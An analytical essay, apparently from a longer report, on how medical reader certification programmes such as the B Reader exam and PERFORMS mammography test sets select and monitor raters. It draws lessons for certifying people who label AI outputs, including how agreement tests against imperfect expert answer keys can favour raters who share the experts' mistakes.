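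Certificates last five years, up from four before 2019. Attfield and Petsonk point out that the exam measures ability at one point in time and does not monitor a reader's ordinary work. *The NIOSH B Reader Certification Program* (1992) reports substantial variability among certified readers, which critics called excessive. NIOSH now says that readings for the federal Black Lung Program may undergo a quality review if they appear inaccurate, but this happens only after someone notices a problem.

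*AIR Pneumo*, a programme for doctors in Asia, uses the same classification system. Zhou and colleagues describe its 60-film exam, which scores sensitivity and specificity separately for three kinds of abnormality. Twelve certified B Readers, who had themselves qualified by agreeing with another panel, supplied the reference labels. The exam includes nine borderline films, but only the clear films count towards sensitivity and specificity.

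The experts scored almost perfectly on these measures, but this means little because their own agreement had determined which films counted toward the score. Grading the density of small opacities was a better check. An answer was correct if it was within one step of the experts' most common answer, and the average trainee was correct on 70% of films. Two of the twelve experts scored well below that, one of them only 30%, so as candidates they might have failed a test based on their own group's answers.

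### Fewer readers

The number of B Readers fell from 772 in 1993 to 189 in 2025, though Laney and colleagues report that it has been stable since about 2019. The remaining readers were getting older, with an average age of 62 in 2018.

Halldin and colleagues think the decline happened partly because hospitals moved to CT scans, medical schools and hospitals taught less about chest X-rays, and the industries that exposed workers to coal dust and asbestos shrank. They note that nobody has studied it systematically. The difficulty of the exam is probably not the main cause, since the number of readers grew from about 100 to 772 while doctors were taking much the same exam.

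Readers may be less willing to go through renewal when they get little work. In ACR's *Expansion of NIOSH B Reader Certification Eligibility* (2025), most of the B Readers who answered its request for feedback said they did not routinely receive cases, and several former readers had let their certificates lapse for lack of demand. ACR argued that there was no shortage of readers and that NIOSH should distribute the work better. It also asked for certificates to last ten years, possibly only for readers who had handled enough cases. Exams are held in person at only a few sites, so a doctor who gets no cases has little reason to make the trip every five years. A company that certifies many AI raters and then gives most of them no work could lose them in the same way.

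ACR also reported that the official study materials contained wrong images and misclassifications. If so, some candidates may have learned answers that the examiners would reject. NIOSH says it is reviewing potential problems.

NIOSH asked whether it should open the exam to nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Of 1,270 comments, 79% were against, and Laney and colleagues say that NIOSH intends to certify only physicians. ACR objected that the exam assumes a doctor's training, so someone without it could grade dust disease correctly and still overlook an early cancer on the same X-ray. The concern is reasonable for anything the exam does not test, although ACR represents radiologists, who have an interest in keeping the work. NIOSH could settle part of the question by adding some X-rays that show cancer and letting other groups sit the exam without certifying them. ACR said in 2026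 that the programme's future in its current form was uncertain.

### Breast screening and biopsy results

Everyone who reads mammograms for Britain's National Health Service (NHS) screening programme must take part in PERFORMS, a recurring quality check. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) describes ten of its test sets, which readers completed between 2012 and 2023. Each set has 60 difficult cases, with many more cancers than ordinary screening produces. Experienced radiologists choose the cases, but the reference label comes from a biopsy or, for healthy women, from a normal result three years later. BREAST, the Australian equivalent, also uses biopsy-confirmed cancers.

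Readers score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (malignant) and mark where they see a problem. A score of 3 or more means they would call the woman back for further tests. The average reader called back 87.5% of the breasts with cancer and correctly cleared 79.2% of the others. Sensitivity fell to 83.2% when readers also had to mark the right place, so some of their correct answers were partly luck, because they had noticed something suspicious that was not the cancer.

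Because the labels don't depend on the readers' opinions, a person or AI system can do better than the readers and get credit for it. Taib and colleagues gave the same cases to a commercial AI system. At its recommended setting, it found about as many cancers as the average reader and correctly cleared 87.4% of the healthy breasts. The system's maker, Lunit, funded the study but had no part in producing it. If the reference labels had come from the readers' majority view, many of the cases where the AI system was right and most readers were wrong would have been counted as the system's mistakes.

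Some human judgement remains even with biopsies. The radiologists who choose the cases decide which kinds of cancer a reader sees, and a slow-growing tumour could go undetected for three years and enter the set as a healthy case. These problems are much smaller than having no outcome, and they are easier to investigate because a later examination can correct the label.

### Shorter tests for research studies

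Medical studies often need readers for a single project and certify them within days. *Training physicians in India to interpret pediatric chest radiographs* (McCollum, Higdon and colleagues, 2021) describes training radiologists and paediatricians to recognise pneumonia by a World Health Organization (WHO) research definition. After three days, the doctors classified 60 X-rays, about half of which showed pneumonia. The cutoff was 80%, and 24 of the 26 doctors who completed both tests passed. A test of this length is fairly reliable, because a reader who is right on 70% of X-rays would pass only about 6% of the time, and one who is right on 90% would almost always pass.

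The training seems to have mattered more than the doctors' speciality. Before training, 12 of 13 radiologists and 6 of 13 paediatricians reached 80%, and afterwards 12 in each group did. This is some evidence against using job titles to decide who may take a test, although all the participants were doctors.

McCollum and colleagues chose X-rays on which experts had largely agreed, and they warn that those in real studies will be harder. They also excluded a category of fainter abnormality, on which readers often disagree, from the scoring. After the final test they dropped two more images because fewer than 10% of the candidates had classified them correctly. Guessing between the two main answers would have produced about 50%, so the candidates shared a view of these images that contradicted the answer key. It would be worth asking the experts to re-examine these images before discarding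 them.

An earlier study of childhood pneumonia, PERCH, set lower cutoffs. McCollum and colleagues report that its readers had to classify at least 50% of 20 images correctly, including 66% of those with pneumonia and 66% of the clear ones. The separate cutoffs prevented anyone from passing by giving the same answer every time. Readers who failed received more training and a different set of images.

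The cutoff was higher in a heart study that used ultrasound to look for fluid in the lungs. Scali, Ciampi and colleagues (2018), in *Quality control of B-lines analysis in stress Echo 2020*, asked heart specialists to score 20 video clips from 0 to 10. An answer counted as correct if it was within one point of the score two experts had agreed on. To pass, readers needed 18 correct answers and a correlation above 0.90 with the experts' scores.

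All 60 readers passed within three attempts. The pass rate among those taking the test was 43% at the first attempt, 71% at the second and 100% at the third. Luck alone would not have raised the rate like this, so the readers must have learned something. But every attempt used the same 20 clips in a different order, so they may have either become better at recognising fluid or remembered the clips.

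Scali and colleagues decided against sending every scan to one central laboratory, as many clinical trials do, because they considered it too expensive and difficult to organise. They also wanted to know how well the method works when ordinary doctors use it. AI developers similarly choose between having a few experts label everything and using a larger group of evaluators who need to be tested.

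### What AI developers could use

The table compares the programmes. A dash means that the published description gives no figure.

| Programme | Test | Source of reference labels | Scoring | Cutoff | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B Reader, old exam | 125 films | Expert panel | Total of six parts | 50 of 100 points | 4 years |
| B Reader, present exam | 72 images and multiple-choice questions | Experts in the classification system | Five domains, with partial credit | Pass in every domain | 5 years |
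| *AIR Pneumo* (Zhou and colleagues) | 60 films | Twelve B Readers | Eight separate scores | – | 5 years |
| PERFORMS (Taib and colleagues) | 60 cases per set | Biopsy or three-year follow-up | Sensitivity, specificity and location | – | Regular new sets |
| Pneumonia in India (McCollum and colleagues) | 60 images | Expert panels | Percent correct | 80% | – |
| PERCH | 20 images | WHO reference readings | Percent correct, overall and by category | 50% overall, 66% in two categories | – |
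| Lung ultrasound (Scali and colleagues) | 20 clips | Two experts | Correct within one point, plus correlation | 18 of 20 and above 0.90 | – |

These cutoffs are no easier to compare than those for AI raters, so they are the least useful part to copy.

Developers could easily measure bias separately from inconsistency wherever raters use a numerical scale. They only need the average difference between a candidate's scores and the reference scores, and how much that difference varies from item to item. If a candidate rates every answer about half a point too harshly, a short explanation may fix the problem, or the developer could adjust their scores by half a point. Neither remedy would help a candidate who is sometimes too harsh and sometimes too lenient.

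Asking for the location of a problem would also transfer well to rating AI outputs. A rater who marks a long answer as unsafe could highlight the sentence that makes it unsafe. If they highlight a harmless mention of a knife and miss the instructions for making a poison, they have the right label for the wrong reason, and will probably miss similar instructions in an answer that doesn't mention a knife. Highlighting takes more time per item, so it may suit an entry test better than everyday work.

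Separate pass marks are useful when one skill can't make up for another. A rater who is excellent at spotting hate speech but can't recognise dangerous medical advice should not label medical answers. Each pass mark needs enough test items to support it, which could make the test very long. The B Reader exam limits its length by using one image to test several domains, and one chatbot answer could likewise test whether a rater notices a false claim, a privacy violation and a poor tone.

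A developer could follow *AIR Pneumo* and mix disputed gold items into the test without scoring them, so they don't need a separate section. If candidates don't know which items are unscored, the developer also learns how newcomers judge cases its own experts disagree on.

Certificates for AI raters should probably expire much sooner than five years, because an AI developer may rewrite its safety policy several times a year, while the classification of dust diseases changes slowly. It makes more sense to retest raters when a rule changes, using new items on that rule, than to repeat the whole exam on a fixed date.

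## Do people who pass the test judge better at work?

The best evidence comes from breast screening, where medical records show which women turned out to have cancer. Mammogram readers who do well on a test tend to find slightly more cancers at work, but the link is too weak to predict a particular reader's performance. In American compensation claims, doctors who had all passed the B Reader exam gave very different readings, and the side that usually hired them was a good predictor of what they would find.

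### Test scores and screening records

Researchers in England compared 452 readers' results on PERFORMS, the NHS programme's recurring test, with their screening records for 2013 to 2016. Each reader had completed at least five sets of 60 test cases and had been the first to read at least 4,500 women's mammograms. The correlation between test and work results was 0.18 for cancer detection, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.15 for the recall rate, the share of women a reader calls back for further tests, and highest, at 0.26, for the share of recalled women who had cancer.

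All three p-values were 0.002 or lower, so the correlations are unlikely to be due to chance. With 452 people, though, even a weak correlation can produce p-values that low. The researchers called the correlations strong, but a correlation of 0.18 means that test results account for only about 3% of the variation in real detection rates.

The true relationship is probably stronger than that, because detection rates in real screening depend a lot on luck. A reader who sees 4,500 women will find about 35 cancers, and chance alone would make the detection rate vary with a standard deviation of about 1.3 per 1,000 women. The actual standard deviation across readers was 1.55 per 1,000. Most of the variation among readers who saw few more than 4,500 women could therefore be luck, which no test can predict.

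PERFORMS also flags outliers, readers who score far below the main group. Over the three years it flagged 56 of the 452 readers at least once. At work, those 56 found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.9 for the others. For someone who reads 5,000 mammograms a year, the minimum in the NHS programme, that is three or four fewer cancers, although a second reader also checks the images and may catch them. The flagged readers called back about the same share of women as the others (5.5% against 5.3%), so reluctance to call women back does not fully explain why they found fewer cancers.

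The detection rates of flagged and unflagged readers overlap heavily. Given the spread of the rates, a randomly chosen flagged reader would have a lower rate than a randomly chosen unflagged one about 63% of the time. That is good enough for the NHS's purpose of deciding whose practice to review and who might need more training, but it would be weak grounds for dismissing anyone.

Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set and Performance*, examined whether a test's design affects how closely its results match performance at work. They gave each of 83 US radiologists one of four sets of 109 mammograms, and 48 of them read a fifth set about two years later. The sets contained either 15 or 30 cancers, and the cancers in some sets were harder to see. Sensitivity in the test correlated with sensitivity at work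 at 0.46 on the harder sets with 15 cancers, but the correlations were close to zero on the sets with 30.

The 0.46 is encouraging for agreement tests in particular, because it suggests that agreement with good experts predicted accuracy to some extent. The reference labels in that comparison came from three senior specialists, who decided which women a reader should recall, while the clinical results depended on who actually had cancer. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.69, and many of the radiologists had seen few cancers at work, 26 on average in the main comparison. This study alone is not enough to conclude that a test should contain few positive items, especially since each cancer in a set of 15 changes measured sensitivity by almost seven percentage points.

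The table adds three older studies that Miglioretti and colleagues summarise.

| Readers | Test | Correlation for finding cancer | Correlation for clearing or recalling women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 452 in England | At least five sets of 60 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| US radiologists, harder sets with 15 cancers | 109 or 110 cases | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| US radiologists, sets with 30 cancers | 109 cases | Near zero | Near zero |
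| 27 in the US (Rutter and Taplin, 2000) | 113 cases | No evidence of a link | 0.41 |
| 20 radiologists (Soh and colleagues) | 60 cases | 0.30 to 0.57, across several measures | No link with test specificity |
| 39 in the UK (Scott and colleagues) | PERFORMS | 0.29 to 0.41, across several measures | Included in the previous column |

The smaller studies often found higher correlations than the English one, but they are more likely to produce a high figure by chance. Their results also differ on which skill a test predicts. Rutter and Taplin found a link for specificity and none for sensitivity, while Soh and colleagues found roughly the reverse.

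Everyone in these studies already read mammograms for a living. Job applicants probably differ from one another more than working professionals do, so a test may predict applicants' job performance better than these correlations suggest. This is hard to check because people who fail an entry test usually don't go on to do the work. An AI developer could answer the question for its own test by paying some failed candidates to label ordinary items that other raters also label, and comparing the results.

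### Behaviour under test conditions

Readers know that they are taking a test, that it contains unusually many cancers, and that their mistakes will not harm any patient. Researchers call the resulting change in behaviour the laboratory effect. It may explain why the recall rate had the weakest correlation in the English study, since calling a woman back in a test has no consequences.

Miglioretti and colleagues compared radiologists' test readings with the original clinical readings of the same mammograms, which were mostly by other radiologists. Sensitivity was about the same, but the test-takers correctly cleared 62% to 69% of the healthy women, depending on the set, while the original readers had cleared 47% to 62%. Perhaps radiologists are more willing to clear a woman when nobody can sue them for missing a cancer. The choice of cases could also explain the difference, if many of the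 healthy women were included because the original reader had recalled them for more tests.

A test score can also reflect how readily someone says "yes" more than how well they tell cases apart. Qenam, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection*, compared the average detection rates of 41 readers in New South Wales in the two years before each reader's first test and the two years after it. The change in detection rate correlated with sensitivity on the test (0.69) and negatively with specificity (−0.53). It hardly correlated at all (0.07) with the area under the curve, which measures how well a reader separates cancers from healthy cases across all levels of caution.

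The readers whose detection rose were those who called more cases suspicious in the test, including more healthy ones. They may have done the same at work, but the study did not report whether they also recalled more healthy women. The changes also seem partly due to chance. The median rate rose from 53 cancers detected per 10,000 women to 62 among the 28 readers who improved, and fell from 62 to 55 among the 13 who declined. An unusually low or high rate in one period tends to be followed by one closer to the average, whether or not the reader takes a test. The study measured change, so it cannot show that high scorers were better readers to begin with.

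### Certified readers in compensation cases

Paul Wheeler, a radiologist at Johns Hopkins University, read X-rays for coal companies that were contesting miners' claims for black lung benefits. In 2013 the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit news organisation working with ABC News, identified more than 1,500 cases decided since 2000 in which Wheeler had read at least one X-ray. In more than 3,400 readings, he never found the severe form of the disease. Other doctors had found it on X-rays in 390 of these cases.

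Biopsies and autopsies provided evidence that did not depend on anyone's reading of an X-ray. Miners or their families submitted them in more than 280 cases where Wheeler had given a negative reading. About half of the results were inconclusive or disputed. Of the rest, 75% showed black lung. Miners who have had a biopsy or died are not typical claimants, so this is not an error rate for all of Wheeler's readings, but it shows that the other doctors were not simply reporting disease indiscriminately.

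Wheeler was properly certified. The Center for Public Integrity reports that Wheeler had passed the B Reader exam for decades, most recently in April 2013, and had served as a test subject when Johns Hopkins helped develop it. *Coal Miners' Struggle for Justice*, NIOSH director John Howard's 2014 testimony to the US Senate, also describes the Johns Hopkins doctor in these reports as a B Reader, without naming him.

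During an interview, Wheeler looked at the standard X-rays that the government uses as examples of dust disease and attributed some of them to a fungal infection. A NIOSH official told the Center for Public Integrity that a doctor who classified those films as negative in the exam would very likely fail. Wheeler evidently could give the answers the exam required, but applied a different rule at work. Under the classification system, readers are supposed to record what is visible and give their opinion of the cause separately, but Wheeler marked a film as negative whenever another disease seemed more likely.

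Money may not explain this. Coal companies paid up to ten times what miners typically paid for a reading, but Johns Hopkins said the fees went to the university, not the doctors. Wheeler said his strict criteria came from a respected mentor and were more honest about the limits of X-rays, and added, "I'd like to be proven wrong with biopsies." Companies had good reason to keep hiring someone with these views, whether or not the fees had influenced them. An exam can't detect the influence of fees or of a reader's own strict criteria if the candidate knows which answers will pass.

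Johns Hopkins suspended the programme soon after the reports appeared. In 2014, according to the Center for Public Integrity, the Labor Department told its officials to treat Wheeler's readings as less credible than positive ones. Jamie Smith Hopkins reports in *Johns Hopkins terminates black lung program* that the department also told about 1,100 miners that it might have wrongly denied their claims because of his readings. By then Wheeler had retired.

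Readers hired by the other side have produced equally suspicious results. In 2004 Gitlin and colleagues, also at Johns Hopkins, had six independent doctors reread 492 chest X-rays from people suing over asbestos. *Study sounds alarm over integrity of expert readers' testimony*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that the original readers, chosen by the plaintiffs' lawyers, saw abnormalities in the lung tissue on 95.9% of the films. The six independent doctors saw them in 4.5% of their 2,952 readings.

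The comparison is less one-sided than it looks, because lawyers had selected these films after their own reader called them positive, which largely guaranteed the 95.9%. The 4.5% is more surprising, because other qualified readers should have found far more of the films abnormal. According to AuntMinnie's *Part I*, a follow-up article, all six independent doctors were themselves certified B Readers. It also reports that a lawyer who defended asbestos companies had helped start the study, and that another B Reader wanted the six to re-read films from their own past work to check whether they over-read too. Without biopsies, the study can't establish how many claimants were ill.

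A much larger study found the same pattern on both sides. *Association between Financial Conflicts of Interest and International Labor Office Classifications* examined 63,780 readings by 264 B Readers for the federal black lung programme between 2000 and 2013, using court records to identify who usually hired each doctor. Doctors who worked mostly for employers found no dust disease in 92.6% of readings, compared with 58.5% for those who worked mostly for the Labor Department and 24.8% for those who worked mostly for miners. More than 50 doctors gave negative readings at least 99% of the time, and 18 found the early form of the disease at least 99% of the time.

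Lawyers choose doctors whose habits they know, so these differences do not prove that payment changed anyone's reading. One comparison by Friedman and colleagues comes closer to showing that it did. The Labor Department commissions the first reading in each claim. Doctors whom employers had ever hired gave negative readings 77.2% of the time when they read first and 90.2% of the time when they read later. The two sets of films differed, but employers have most reason to ask for another reading when the first one found disease, so the later films probably showed more disease. For doctors whom miners had ever hired, the share of negative readings fell only from 52.3% to 48.4%.

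Differences this large also occur outside lawsuits. Between 1990 and 2004, 33 B Readers in a US Navy asbestos programme each reported dust disease on between 1.9% and 32.3% of the X-rays they read. Some may have seen sicker people, but certification had clearly not given them a common standard.

A company that rates AI outputs may face a milder form of the same pressure if its client also built the model. Howard recommended in his testimony using several independent readers, choosing them at random and hiding who supplied the image. For AI outputs, this would mean hiding which developer's model wrote an answer and not letting the developer pick the raters. After the Wheeler reports, NIOSH changed its form so that readers must record every visible finding, whatever they believe caused it. Similarly, raters could use a safety form to record whether an answer contains instructions for making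 a weapon before recording whether they think it is harmful.

### Crowd workers who passed a two-step filter

In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) tested a way to find reliable people to evaluate AI-written summaries. They recruited 200 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. All had completed more than 1,000 tasks, and clients had approved at least 99% of their work. Even so, 62 failed a simple check of whether they were reading the instructions.

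Workers first judged three summaries on six yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a summary was grammatical and faithful to the article. The researchers' own answers were the reference labels, and only the 26 workers who made at most one mistake advanced. The second stage had ten longer tasks, each with an article and four summaries to score from 1 to 10. It had no accuracy cutoff, so workers passed by finishing, and twelve did. The whole process cost about $43 for each worker found.

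Workers who passed the filter agreed with one another more than unfiltered workers did. In a third task they scored how much information pairs of summaries had in common, and the eight who finished reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53. The 276 workers who had not gone through the filter reached 0.08 on the same task.

On a random sample of 50 questions, the scores of workers who passed the filter had a correlation of just 0.03 with the experts' scores. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.61 to 0.65, so the workers may have matched the experts fairly well or not at all. About ten items would normally give an interval that wide. GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the same experts' scores, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.96. This suggests that a careful judge could have predicted the experts' answers, though the two intervals overlap. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their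 filter does not guarantee correct labels and recommend adding a separate check for correctness.

One worker passed the first step but then, in the longer tasks, often submitted scores in less time than most people would need to read the article, and agreed poorly with everyone else. Removing this worker raised the group's alpha from 0.40 to 0.45. A short entry test gives workers a reason to be careful for only a few minutes, after which payment per task rewards them for working fast.

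Later projects have reported how their certified raters did at work, but mostly as a group. The agreement figures from the German TikTok study and the Bangla project, for example, don't show whether the raters with the best entry scores later did the best work. To answer that, a project would have to publish each rater's entry score beside a later measure of accuracy, as the mammography studies did.

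### Checking raters after they have passed

Hidden gold items directly address the laboratory effect. If raters can't tell which items have reference labels, they have to treat every item as though it might count. The hidden items would also expose raters who stop reading, get tired, or gradually forget the guidelines.

The main drawback of monitoring raters with gold items is delay. Suppose an organisation reviews each rater after every 50 gold items and flags anyone with ten or more mistakes. It will flag 96% of raters whose accuracy has fallen to 70%, and only about 2.5% of those who are still 90% accurate. If 2% of the work consists of gold items, as in the Bangla project, a rater at 70% accuracy will have labelled about 2,500 items before the review, around 750 of them wrongly. Repeated reviews also flag more good raters by mistake. Someone who is always 90% accurate has about a 22%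 chance of at least one flag over ten reviews, so a flag should lead to a closer look and not to automatic dismissal.

Rare categories make this harder. If 1% of outputs are unsafe and the gold items have the same mix, a rater will see one unsafe gold item in every 5,000 pieces of work. English breast screening has the same problem with its clinical records, so it combines three years of them and still relies on a test containing a high proportion of cancers to spot problems sooner. An organisation can add more unsafe gold items, but raters may then learn to recognise them, particularly if the same examples are repeated.

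Gold items also go out of date. When a developer changes its policy, raters who have learned the new rule lose marks if their answers are still scored against the old reference labels. If someone's score falls right after a policy change, the cause may be an outdated answer key.

Hidden items would have helped in Wheeler's case only if an independent body could have mixed them in with the coal companies' films. NIOSH had no such power. Howard told the Senate that it had never monitored B Readers' work outside its own programmes, and that he knew of only two B Readers since 1978 who had lost their medical licences over how they classified X-rays. He described plans with the Labor Department for a quality check in which other readers would classify some of the films again. A labelling company that checks its own raters has a weaker version of the same problem, because every rater it removes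 costs it money.

Some of the most extreme readers would have stood out even without gold items. If an organisation assigns items at random, raters should use any given label at about the same rate as one another. When most raters flag 50 outputs per 1,000 and one flags 10, that person is almost certainly applying a different standard. The comparison doesn't show whose standard is right, but it requires no extra labelling and uses every label the rater produces.

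No amount of monitoring is likely to make raters interchangeable. Attfield and Petsonk describe how Britain's National Coal Board had its readers classify special batches of X-rays repeatedly for many years, yet consistent differences remained even among highly experienced readers. Hidden gold items, like the entry test, miss any mistake that a rater shares with the people who wrote the reference labels.

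## What does an agreement test select for when the experts are wrong?

If candidates' mistakes are unrelated to the experts' mistakes, an agreement test still favours the more accurate candidates, although a good candidate's score will be too low. If some candidates make the same mistakes as the experts, the test favours those candidates, and it can pass a poor rater while failing an excellent one. The people who pass may write the next reference labels and repeat the experts' mistakes in them.

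### When the mistakes are independent

Suppose each item has two possible labels, such as safe and unsafe. The candidate is right with probability a and the reference label is right with probability r. Suppose also that an error in one makes an error in the other neither more nor less likely. The two labels match if both are right, which has probability ar. They also match if both are wrong, because there is only one wrong label to give. So

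expected agreement = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r) = (1 − r) + a(2r − 1)

A candidate who never makes a mistake (a = 1) should expect to score only r. If the experts are right on 85% of items, that score is 85%.

The second form of the equation shows that expected agreement rises with a whenever r is above one half. Even if the experts are right only 60% of the time, a better candidate has a higher expected score than a worse one. The best defence of testing people against imperfect experts is that an organisation can rank candidates correctly without a correct answer key.

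Some candidates are more accurate than the answer key. Cormack and Kołcz (2009) report in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* that labels from email users or outside adjudicators contained more errors than the best spam filters made, even when those filters were trained on labels from the same source.

An imperfect key still distorts the cutoff. With r at 85%, each extra percentage point of accuracy adds only 0.7 points to the expected score. A rater who is right 90% of the time can expect to score 78%, and one who is right 70% of the time, 64%. A tester who sets the cutoff at 80%, hoping to admit people who are right 80% of the time, in effect requires them to be right about 93% of the time.

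The test also needs more items, because the scores are closer together. To measure a 90% rater as precisely as a perfect key would, a tester needs about four times as many items if r is 85%, and about 1.7 times as many if r is 95%. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, calculated a similar ratio for testing classifiers and found it surprisingly low at realistic error rates.

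*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proves a related result for any number of categories. It assumes that errors in the key depend only on an item's true category, and that the key's most common label for each category is the correct one. Under these assumptions, a perfect classifier has the highest expected agreement with the key.

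Their theorem doesn't guarantee the correct ranking below first place. Suppose half the items in a test are unsafe, and the reference labels are wrong on 30% of the unsafe items but only 2% of the safe ones. One candidate catches every unsafe output but wrongly flags 15% of the safe ones. Another never flags a safe output but misses 20% of the unsafe ones. The first is right more often (92.5% against 90%) but agrees with the reference less often (77% against 80%). The second candidate makes mistakes only on unsafe items, where the experts are also unreliable, so their mistakes overlap even if they are independent within each category.

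### When a candidate shares the experts' mistakes

This kind of overlap is probably common. The same items tend to be difficult for everyone, and people who learned from the same teachers or guidelines may share misconceptions. An example shows how much this can matter. A test has 100 items, and the reference is wrong on 15 of them.

| | Right where the reference is wrong (15 items) | Right where the reference is right (85 items) | True accuracy | Agreement |
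|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate B | 15 | 81 | 96% | 81% |
| Candidate S | 0 | 75 | 75% | 90% |

With a cutoff of 85%, S passes and B fails. B loses four points for mistakes and 15 for being right when the experts were wrong. S makes more than six times as many mistakes as B, but 15 of them earn points because they match the experts' mistakes.

A general rule follows from counting the items on which exactly one of the two labels is wrong. Let e be the candidate's error rate, e_ref the error rate of the reference, and s the share of items on which both are wrong. For two possible labels,

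agreement = 1 − e − e_ref + 2s

With two labels, a less accurate candidate outscores a more accurate one when the gap in errors shared with the reference is more than half the gap in total errors. S makes 21 more errors than B and shares 15 more with the reference, so S scores higher. With more than two labels, a shared error earns a point only when the candidate and the reference choose the same wrong label, so a less accurate candidate needs more shared errors to score higher.

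S is an extreme case, but candidates who are closer in ability can change places with much less overlap. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split the rate at which two judges are both wrong into the part expected by chance and a part due to correlation:

s = e · e_ref + ρ · √(e(1 − e)) · √(e_ref(1 − e_ref))

Here ρ is the correlation between the candidate's errors and the experts' errors, with 0 meaning no relationship. For S it is about 0.73, but a much weaker correlation can be enough to put a less accurate candidate ahead. Suppose the experts are right 85% of the time. A candidate who is right 88% of the time and whose errors correlate with theirs at 0.25 has an expected score of 82.4%, slightly more than the 82.2% for a candidate who is right 96% of the time and makes independent errors.

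A correlation of 0.25 is plausible. It is the average that Gorbett and colleagues found between the text answers of pairs of AI models judging the same false claims. The correlation between a human candidate and a panel of experts could be higher or lower.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they assess a new diagnostic test against an older, imperfect one. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example in which the older test detects only half of sick patients and the new one detects 80%. If the two tests miss patients independently, the new test's measured sensitivity is 80%, which is correct. If their results among sick patients correlate at 0.4, its measured sensitivity is 96%, because many of the patients it misses are ones the older test also called healthy. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy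 metrics*, shows in simulations that even a classifier with no more skill than a coin toss can score fairly high against an imperfect reference.

Inverting the first formula does not reliably correct the scores. It gives an estimated accuracy of 94% for B, which is close to the truth, but 107% for S, which is impossible. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tested several more sophisticated corrections that also assume independent errors, and all of them performed poorly when the errors were related.

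The impossible 107% is still useful as a sign that S shared some of the key's mistakes. S scored 90% against a key that was 85% right, so S must have shared at least five of its 15 errors. A candidate who scored 100% would have shared all 15. If the cutoff is higher than the key's accuracy on the test items, everyone who passes shares some of the experts' mistakes.

The tester rarely knows how accurate the answer key is. Agreement among the experts doesn't prove that it's accurate, because they may share the same mistakes. This is a good reason to be suspicious of very high cutoffs on items that call for judgement.

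### How the error can last

An organisation that needs new gold items usually asks the people it already trusts to supply them, and these people increasingly include raters who passed the old test. Whether those raters repeat the old test's mistakes depends on how many applicants shared those mistakes before taking it.

Suppose the incumbent experts who set the reference labels wrongly treat coded threats as harmless, and coded threats make up five items in a 100-item test. Half of the applicants share this view, and the other half judge coded threats correctly. On the remaining 95 items, every applicant gives the reference label 94% of the time. If passing requires 90% agreement, an applicant who shares the experts' view passes 97% of the time, and an applicant who judges coded threats correctly passes 49% of the time. About two-thirds of the people who pass therefore hold the mistaken view.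 If three people who passed are chosen at random to label new coded threats by majority vote, they get 74% wrong on average. Three people chosen at random from all applicants would get 50% wrong.

By the same calculation, just over a third of applicants in this example must hold a mistaken view for it to become the majority view among those who pass. If fewer hold it, most of the newly certified raters judge these items correctly, and their votes will tend to correct the key. The loop is therefore most dangerous when a mistake is already widespread in a profession or among applicants.

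Candidates can also learn the experts' error while trying to pass. Someone who fails, studies the expected answers and tries again may learn to give the wrong label for coded threats. The B Reader exam has no limit on attempts, which is fair to candidates but gives them many chances to learn whatever the experts believe.

Parts of this loop exist in practice. B Readers have revised the image-quality part of their own exam, and twelve of them supplied the reference labels for *AIR Pneumo*. Moyo, Chuturgoon and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Reader Variability in the Classification of Pneumoconiosis*, had three specialists from different countries classify 576 chest X-rays of gold miners in Zimbabwe. All three had at least 15 years' experience, but only one was a certified B Reader. When no two readers gave the same detailed grade and their readings fell into different main categories, the study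 used the B Reader's answer as the consensus, citing that reader's certificate and greater experience with the classification system.

This rule gave the B Reader the final word on the films the readers disagreed about most. The choice of reader could matter a lot, since one of the three saw signs of dust disease in 34% of the miners and another in 15%. Moyo and colleagues mainly measured how much the readers differed, and those results don't depend on the consensus. But if someone later used the consensus labels to certify new readers, one person's habits would become the standard on the most disputed films.

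In *Development of an expert-annotated chest X-ray dataset to support AI validation*, Tanomkiat, Timsina and colleagues (2026) treat B Readers as authorities on another disease, tuberculosis. Six B Readers examined 1,097 X-rays from Thailand for signs of it. Three of them read each image, and the majority decided its label. Tanomkiat and colleagues offer the labeled dataset as a reliable reference for checking AI systems.

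They also had laboratory tests for the bacteria, so the readers' mistakes are visible. The readers agreed very closely about what the X-rays showed, with a kappa of 0.83 across all findings, yet individual readers missed between 9% and 23% of the tuberculosis cases. Some of those patients may have had normal-looking X-rays, in which case the readers described the image correctly. Even so, as with the mammograms, an AI system that noticed tuberculosis the majority had missed would lose marks under the majority's labels.

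Software can make the loop automatic. *Quality Control Features*, the documentation for the data-labelling program Potato, describes an optional setting that turns an ordinary item into a gold item once enough raters agree on it. In the example settings, three raters must agree unanimously. The program doesn't score those three on the new gold item, but it does score anyone who labels it later, so if the three were wrong, a fourth rater who gives the right answer is marked wrong.

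Unanimity is a good safeguard against independent mistakes. If each of three raters has a 20% chance of being wrong about an item with two possible labels, only about 1.5% of their unanimous answers will be wrong. But when most raters share a mistake, requiring unanimity makes the label more likely to be wrong. Two-thirds of the certified raters misjudge the coded threats mentioned earlier, so when three of them agree on one, the label will be wrong almost 90% of the time.

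The program Potato leaves automated raters out of the count, because tools that rely on the same database could put their shared error into the answer key before a person has seen the item. People who have passed the same entry test may also share errors, so their agreement deserves some of the same caution.

None of these cases shows a particular error passing from one panel of experts to the next. Showing this would require an organisation to keep its old answer keys and compare them with later evidence, which organisations seldom have a reason to do.

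### What audits of answer keys have found

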